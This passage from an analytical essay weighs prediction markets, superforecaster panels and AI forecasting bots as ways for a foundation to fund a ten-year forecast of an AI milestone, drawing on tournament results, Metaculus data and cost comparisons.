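The reward for research is not much better. Suppose Ada starts at 50%, and a day of reading would move her forecast to either 30% or 70%. Anyone can collect $750 by answering 50% without thinking, whichever way the question resolves. The reading raises Ada's expected payment to $790. The extra $40 is worth $27 today, which pays for about sixteen minutes of her time at $100 an hour. To compensate her for eight hours of reading, the foundation would have to promise her about $30,000.

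The ten-year market would give her no more reason to read, because at a price of 50 cents she wouldn't trade whether she thought the probability was 30% or 70%.

### Why people forecast carefully anyway

In practice, sponsors mostly pay forecasters for their time and rely on reputation to reward accuracy. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA funded from 2011 to 2015, gave each participant a gift card for making at least 25 forecasts in a season, regardless of accuracy. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems*, the card was worth $150 in the first season and $250 after that. The project also published the names of its 50 best forecasters and gave the top 2% the title of superforecaster. It grouped the superforecasters together in the next season and invited them to workshops with their travel paid.

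Many people forecast without being paid. About 1,900 have answered Metaculus's stronger AGI question, which closes in 2199. The site gives them points, but these are a weak incentive on distant questions. Forecasters can usually gain points by copying the current median, so the 1,900 forecasts may reflect far fewer independent opinions. Metaculus once asked whether the site would still exist in 2030. According to a note on the question, 99% was the best answer for anyone who wanted points, because a site that had closed couldn't take any away.

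Interim scores are a third way to motivate people. The foundation could ask its panel about the next year's AI results alongside the ten-year milestone, score those answers every year and replace people who do badly. This gives forecasters a reason to keep following the subject. The foundation can use the scores to decide whom to trust on the ten-year question only if people who forecast well in the short term also forecast well in the long term.

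### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has the best evidence on that point. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

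The discussion hardly brought the two groups' estimates closer together. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

Three years later, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

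| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Four results from one period of fast progress can't prove that superforecasters always underestimate AI, but they are relevant to anyone using the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, which comes from the same tournament.

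The foundation can't fix this by assuming that forecasters underestimate technology in general, because the same people overestimated green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual did no better than a program that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend line. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

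The institute also compared each person's accuracy on these short-term questions with their forecasts of disaster by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so in this tournament a sponsor could not have used interim scores to decide whether to believe 3% or 0.38%. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, when forecasters' records will cover eight years instead of three.

### An expert panel and Metaculus on AGI

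The Forecasting Research Institute's current survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), planned as three years of monthly surveys of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Repeating the survey lets readers see how opinions change and compare early answers with results.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May 2026 round, which included a question about AGI. The panel first gave the chance that more than half of LEAP's members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this to happen, if it does. AGI here means a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mostly non-physical job better than nine in ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

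The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median year of 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because the dates assume it happens before 2100, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach one half until the late 2050s.

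Metaculus's median for its stronger AGI question is November 2030, about twenty years earlier than either group's. Much of the difference probably comes from the wording. Metaculus requires a system to pass a list of tests that take hours at most, while LEAP requires one that is superior in every office profession, is affordable and has convinced most of the panel. LEAP's members expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks, with an 80% success rate, by 2030 (the experts) or 2028 (the superforecasters). They seem to think a lot remains to be done after that.

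The question also depends on a panel to judge it. The Forecasting Research Institute planned LEAP for three years, so somebody would have to reconvene the panel in 2050. People can also easily confuse a forecast of what a panel will say with a forecast of the event itself. A forecast that 25% of the panel will call progress rapid, for example, does not mean that there is a 25% chance of rapid progress. After *Introducing LEAP* came out, a forum writer called titotal showed that the institute had misreported the answers to a question of this type, and the institute corrected the error.

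Survey forecasts can also change a lot in a short time. At the end of October 2025, the median for the stronger question on Metaculus was June 2033, and the upper quartile was June 2045. By 2026 these had moved earlier, to November 2030 and October 2036. An earlier copy of the page, from when the question had 1,499 forecasters, showed a median of April 2030. A foundation that had planned its grants around the October median would have needed to bring them forward by about two and a half years within a year.

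LEAP's members moved in the same direction, though less sharply. The institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology as important as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the same experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters. They may still be raising their forecasts too slowly. They expected that by the end of 2026 the longest software task AI could do with an 80% success rate would be about three and a half hours, but before the survey closed, the research group METR had already measured a model at three hours and six minutes.

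Surveys let a sponsor ask more questions than a market would. Metaculus, for example, has a series about the world five years after AGI. The 35 people who forecast economic growth expect the world economy to grow by about 7.4% a year, and the 28 who forecast American employment expect 39.7% of the population to have jobs. Forecasts from so few people are weak evidence, but a market on the same questions would probably have had no traders.

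### Markets and polls on the same questions

Markets and polls can be compared fairly only when they forecast the same events at the same time. The Good Judgment Project provided three such comparisons. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, it randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll and had them forecast 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll. But Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* reports that the most accurate forecasts came from poll teams of up to 15 people, after the researchers weighted each person's forecasts by track record.

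Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls*, made the comparison within the same people. They had 535 volunteers trade on 113 world events, and made each of them state a probability before every order. Nobody earned anything for stating it accurately. The table shows the average Brier scores (lower is better), halved to match the scale used for election forecasts:

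| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| The same, using only the latest fifth of beliefs | 0.125 |
| The same, with more weight on accurate people | 0.109 |
| The same, moved away from 50% | 0.105 |
| Average of the last row and the market price | 0.105 |

The last adjustment to the beliefs may look like a trick, but it has a good reason. Suppose that Ada and Ben each know one encouraging fact, and either fact alone justifies a forecast of 70%. Someone who knew both would say 84%, but the average of Ada's and Ben's forecasts is still 70%. The researchers corrected for this with

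p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

which turns 70% into 84%.

The adjusted beliefs scored better than the prices, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The average of prices and beliefs clearly beat the prices, scoring better on 85% of the questions. So the traders knew things that the prices did not reflect.

This suggests that if the foundation runs a ten-year market, it could very cheaply require traders to state a probability with every order. The foundation would then learn things it can't learn from the price. It should also ask for probabilities from people who decide not to trade, since the long wait keeps most of them out.

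In the third comparison, from *Crowd Prediction Systems*, an LMSR market and team polls forecast the same 136 questions. Here are the Brier scores, again halved, with the number of forecasters in brackets:

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market | 0.108 (404) | 0.087 (122) |
| Team poll | 0.102 (430) | 0.078 (139) |

The polls did slightly better in both columns, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using superforecasters cut the error by about a fifth, although there were only a third as many of them. Even a plain average of their forecasts beat the best weighted average of the larger crowd. Most superforecasters had chosen their system or stayed in the one they knew, so the comparison between their market and their poll was not randomised. Still, whom the foundation recruits probably matters more than whether they trade or answer a poll.

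It is much less clear what these results imply for a ten-year question. Half of the project's questions lasted less than 82 days, and ten years is about 45 times as long. The weighting relies on track records that forecasters build up as questions resolve, and the persuasion tournament gives little reason to think that such records identify the best long-term forecasters. Moving the average away from 50% helps when people have different evidence, but if they have all read the same articles about AI, it only exaggerates any mistake they share.

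The markets in these studies also used play money, so traders gave up no interest while they waited. But order-book markets did worse than team polls when the outcome was months away, and about as well in the final weeks. If that pattern holds over years, polls have the advantage, though it may also reflect thin early trading.

### AI forecasters

A sponsor doesn't need to motivate an AI forecaster with a prize in 2036, and pays for its computing instead. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander 2026) describes an AI forecaster as a commercial language model inside a program that leads it through a long research process, with search tools and advice at each stage.

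Metaculus runs regular contests between such programs, which it calls bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters. It takes the median forecast of each team on Yes/No questions and scores one against the other. At zero the two are equally good, and a negative score means that the professionals were ahead:

| Season | Score of the bot team |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
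| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculated that the summer gap was very small compared with the noise (p = 0.935), a statistical tie. The bot team consisted of the ten best bots. Individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

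AI systems have also done well in other contests. As recently as October 2025, the best model trailed superforecasters by 0.02 on the Brier score in ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). By July 2026 the institute had published a post called *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, counted five AI systems in the top ten of the Metaculus Cup in August. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the first two places.

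Trading profits are another sign, though a less reliable one. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the story, but founders whose AIs lost money probably don't talk about it at conferences.

Two serious objections apply to using these results for a ten-year AI question. The contests cover short-term questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, and the AI may be getting its accuracy from people's forecasts. *The copier line* calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none could be proved to beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI that relies on market prices can't avoid following the market when it overreacts to news.

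Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a reason to say this, and its claim that Metaculus's professionals always win by a large margin no longer fits the 2026 results. But the objection matters a great deal for the foundation. Copying the market is an excellent strategy on a question about next month's interest rates, whereas an AI that copied the price on a ten-year AI question might just give the foundation its own starting price back.

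The foundation also cannot test today's models on old ten-year questions, because their training text runs to 2026 and includes the outcomes of questions asked in 2016.

### Do AI traders make small markets cheaper?

Some writers on prediction markets expect AI to make small markets viable. If an AI can do a trader's research for a few dollars, a much smaller subsidy should be enough to attract traders.

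First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gives an idea of what AI forecasts might cost. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted ten research problems for $36, or $3.60 each. Forecasting is a different task, but a long piece of reasoning should cost roughly the same.

Suppose the foundation wants its LMSR market to reward somebody for correcting a ten-point error, from 50% to 60%. The table shows the subsidy that would pay for one forecast:

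| Who does the research | Cost | b | Foundation's largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert, for an hour | $100 | 4,966 | $3,442 |
| An AI, in one run | $3.60 | 179 | $124 |

The saving is large, but with a subsidy of $124, anyone can move the price from 50% to 60% for $40. The harm is smaller only if dozens of AI traders are watching and each expects to be the first to move the price back.

AI traders don't shorten the wait either. The owner of an AI can buy a bond instead, as Ben can, so the no-trade band on a ten-year contract is as wide as before. Cheap research helps most with contracts that settle within a year, where the cost of research is the main obstacle to trading.

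If all the traders are AI systems working from public information, the foundation probably doesn't need a market either, because it could run the same models itself and take the median of their forecasts. A market is still useful if outsiders know something the foundation's models don't, or have built a better forecaster than the foundation could.

### When the models make the same mistake

Averaging many forecasts works because individual errors partly cancel. The errors of similar AI models may not. If each forecast is typically wrong by 20 points, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts is typically wrong by

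20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| Correlation between errors | 1 forecast | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 6.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 0.3 | 20 points | 12.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 0.8 | 20 points | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |

If the correlation is 0.8, the foundation gains almost nothing by paying for a hundred forecasts instead of one. The correlation on ten-year questions is unknown because no ten-year forecast by a current model has resolved.

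Short-term results show that adding more bots soon stops helping. In the spring contest, Metaculus (2026) found that teams of two to ten bots scored about −2 against the professionals, while the best bot alone scored −4.5. Teams of more than ten did worse, and the team of all 173 did clearly worse. Wilson gives a score of −12.08 for all 274 bots together in the summer contest. Some of that decline comes from adding weak bots, not from shared errors. Some bot makers try to reduce shared errors. For example, the best open-source entry in the spring included the model Grok because its errors tended to differ from those of the other models.

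There are more reasons to expect AI forecasters to make the same mistakes on questions about AI. The models have learned from much the same text, including the same company announcements and Metaculus medians. Their developers also have an interest in how people see the future of AI, though nobody has shown that this affects the forecasts.

Shared instructions can also bias AI forecasters in the same direction. Metaculus tells its own bots, in a standard prompt, that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice suits most questions, but it would have misled anyone forecasting AI benchmarks in 2022, when people who expected slow change put a 2.3% chance on something that happened three years later.

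As a precaution, the foundation can use models from several developers and run each one with and without access to published forecasts. If the answers move to the Metaculus median when the models can see it, the models add little to that median. The foundation can also ask for the chance of the milestone by several deadlines, in separate runs, and check that the chance never falls as the deadline gets later.

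Another problem is that the foundation will replace its models many times over ten years, and a new model may give 50% where the old one gave 35% on the same day with the same news. A reader of the chart would think something had happened in AI research. To avoid this, the foundation should run the old and new models side by side whenever it switches, and report the difference separately.

### What $10,000 buys

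The foundation can now compare three ways of spending its $10,000 on the ten-year question:

| | Market maker | Panel | AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the money buys | An LMSR with a loss limit of $10,000 | 100 hours of skilled forecasters at $100 an hour | About 2,800 runs at $3.60, or 53 at $189 |
| What the foundation sees | One price, at all times | Each person's forecast and reasons | Forecasts and reasons, as often as it likes |
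| Effect of the ten-year wait | Traders stay out unless their views are extreme | None, if it pays for time | None |
| Main weakness | The price may hardly move | Little reward for extra effort | Models may share an error |

ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built on the same OpenAI model, cost $189 per problem in First Proof's test. It solved nine of the ten problems, compared with seven for the model alone. A careful AI forecaster with search tools would probably cost between the two figures.

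The market maker might cost much less than $10,000, because traders may not take the money. If only Ben trades, he stops at 46 cents, and if No wins, the foundation pays him about $1,010 more than it received. The foundation has then paid for a forecast of 46%, although Ben believes the probability is 20%. Paying interest on traders' stakes would bring the price close to 26 cents, so without interest the market maker is the worst of the three choices.

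The foundation could hire ten good forecasters for the panel. Each would spend five hours on the question at the start and half an hour updating their forecast every year, or 100 hours in total over the decade. At the Good Judgment Project's rate of $250 for at least 25 forecasts, the same $10,000 would pay forty people to make a thousand forecasts, but would cover only $10 worth of attention per forecast.

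The panel and the AI forecasts can share the budget. The panel's first round costs $5,000. The ten yearly updates cost $500 each, or about $4,040 in today's money if the foundation keeps the funds in bonds at 4% until it needs them. The remaining $960 pays for about 270 AI runs, or roughly two a month for ten years. Later runs may be cheaper, since the cost of running OpenAI's model on ten problems fell from $117 to $36 between First Proof's second and third tests.
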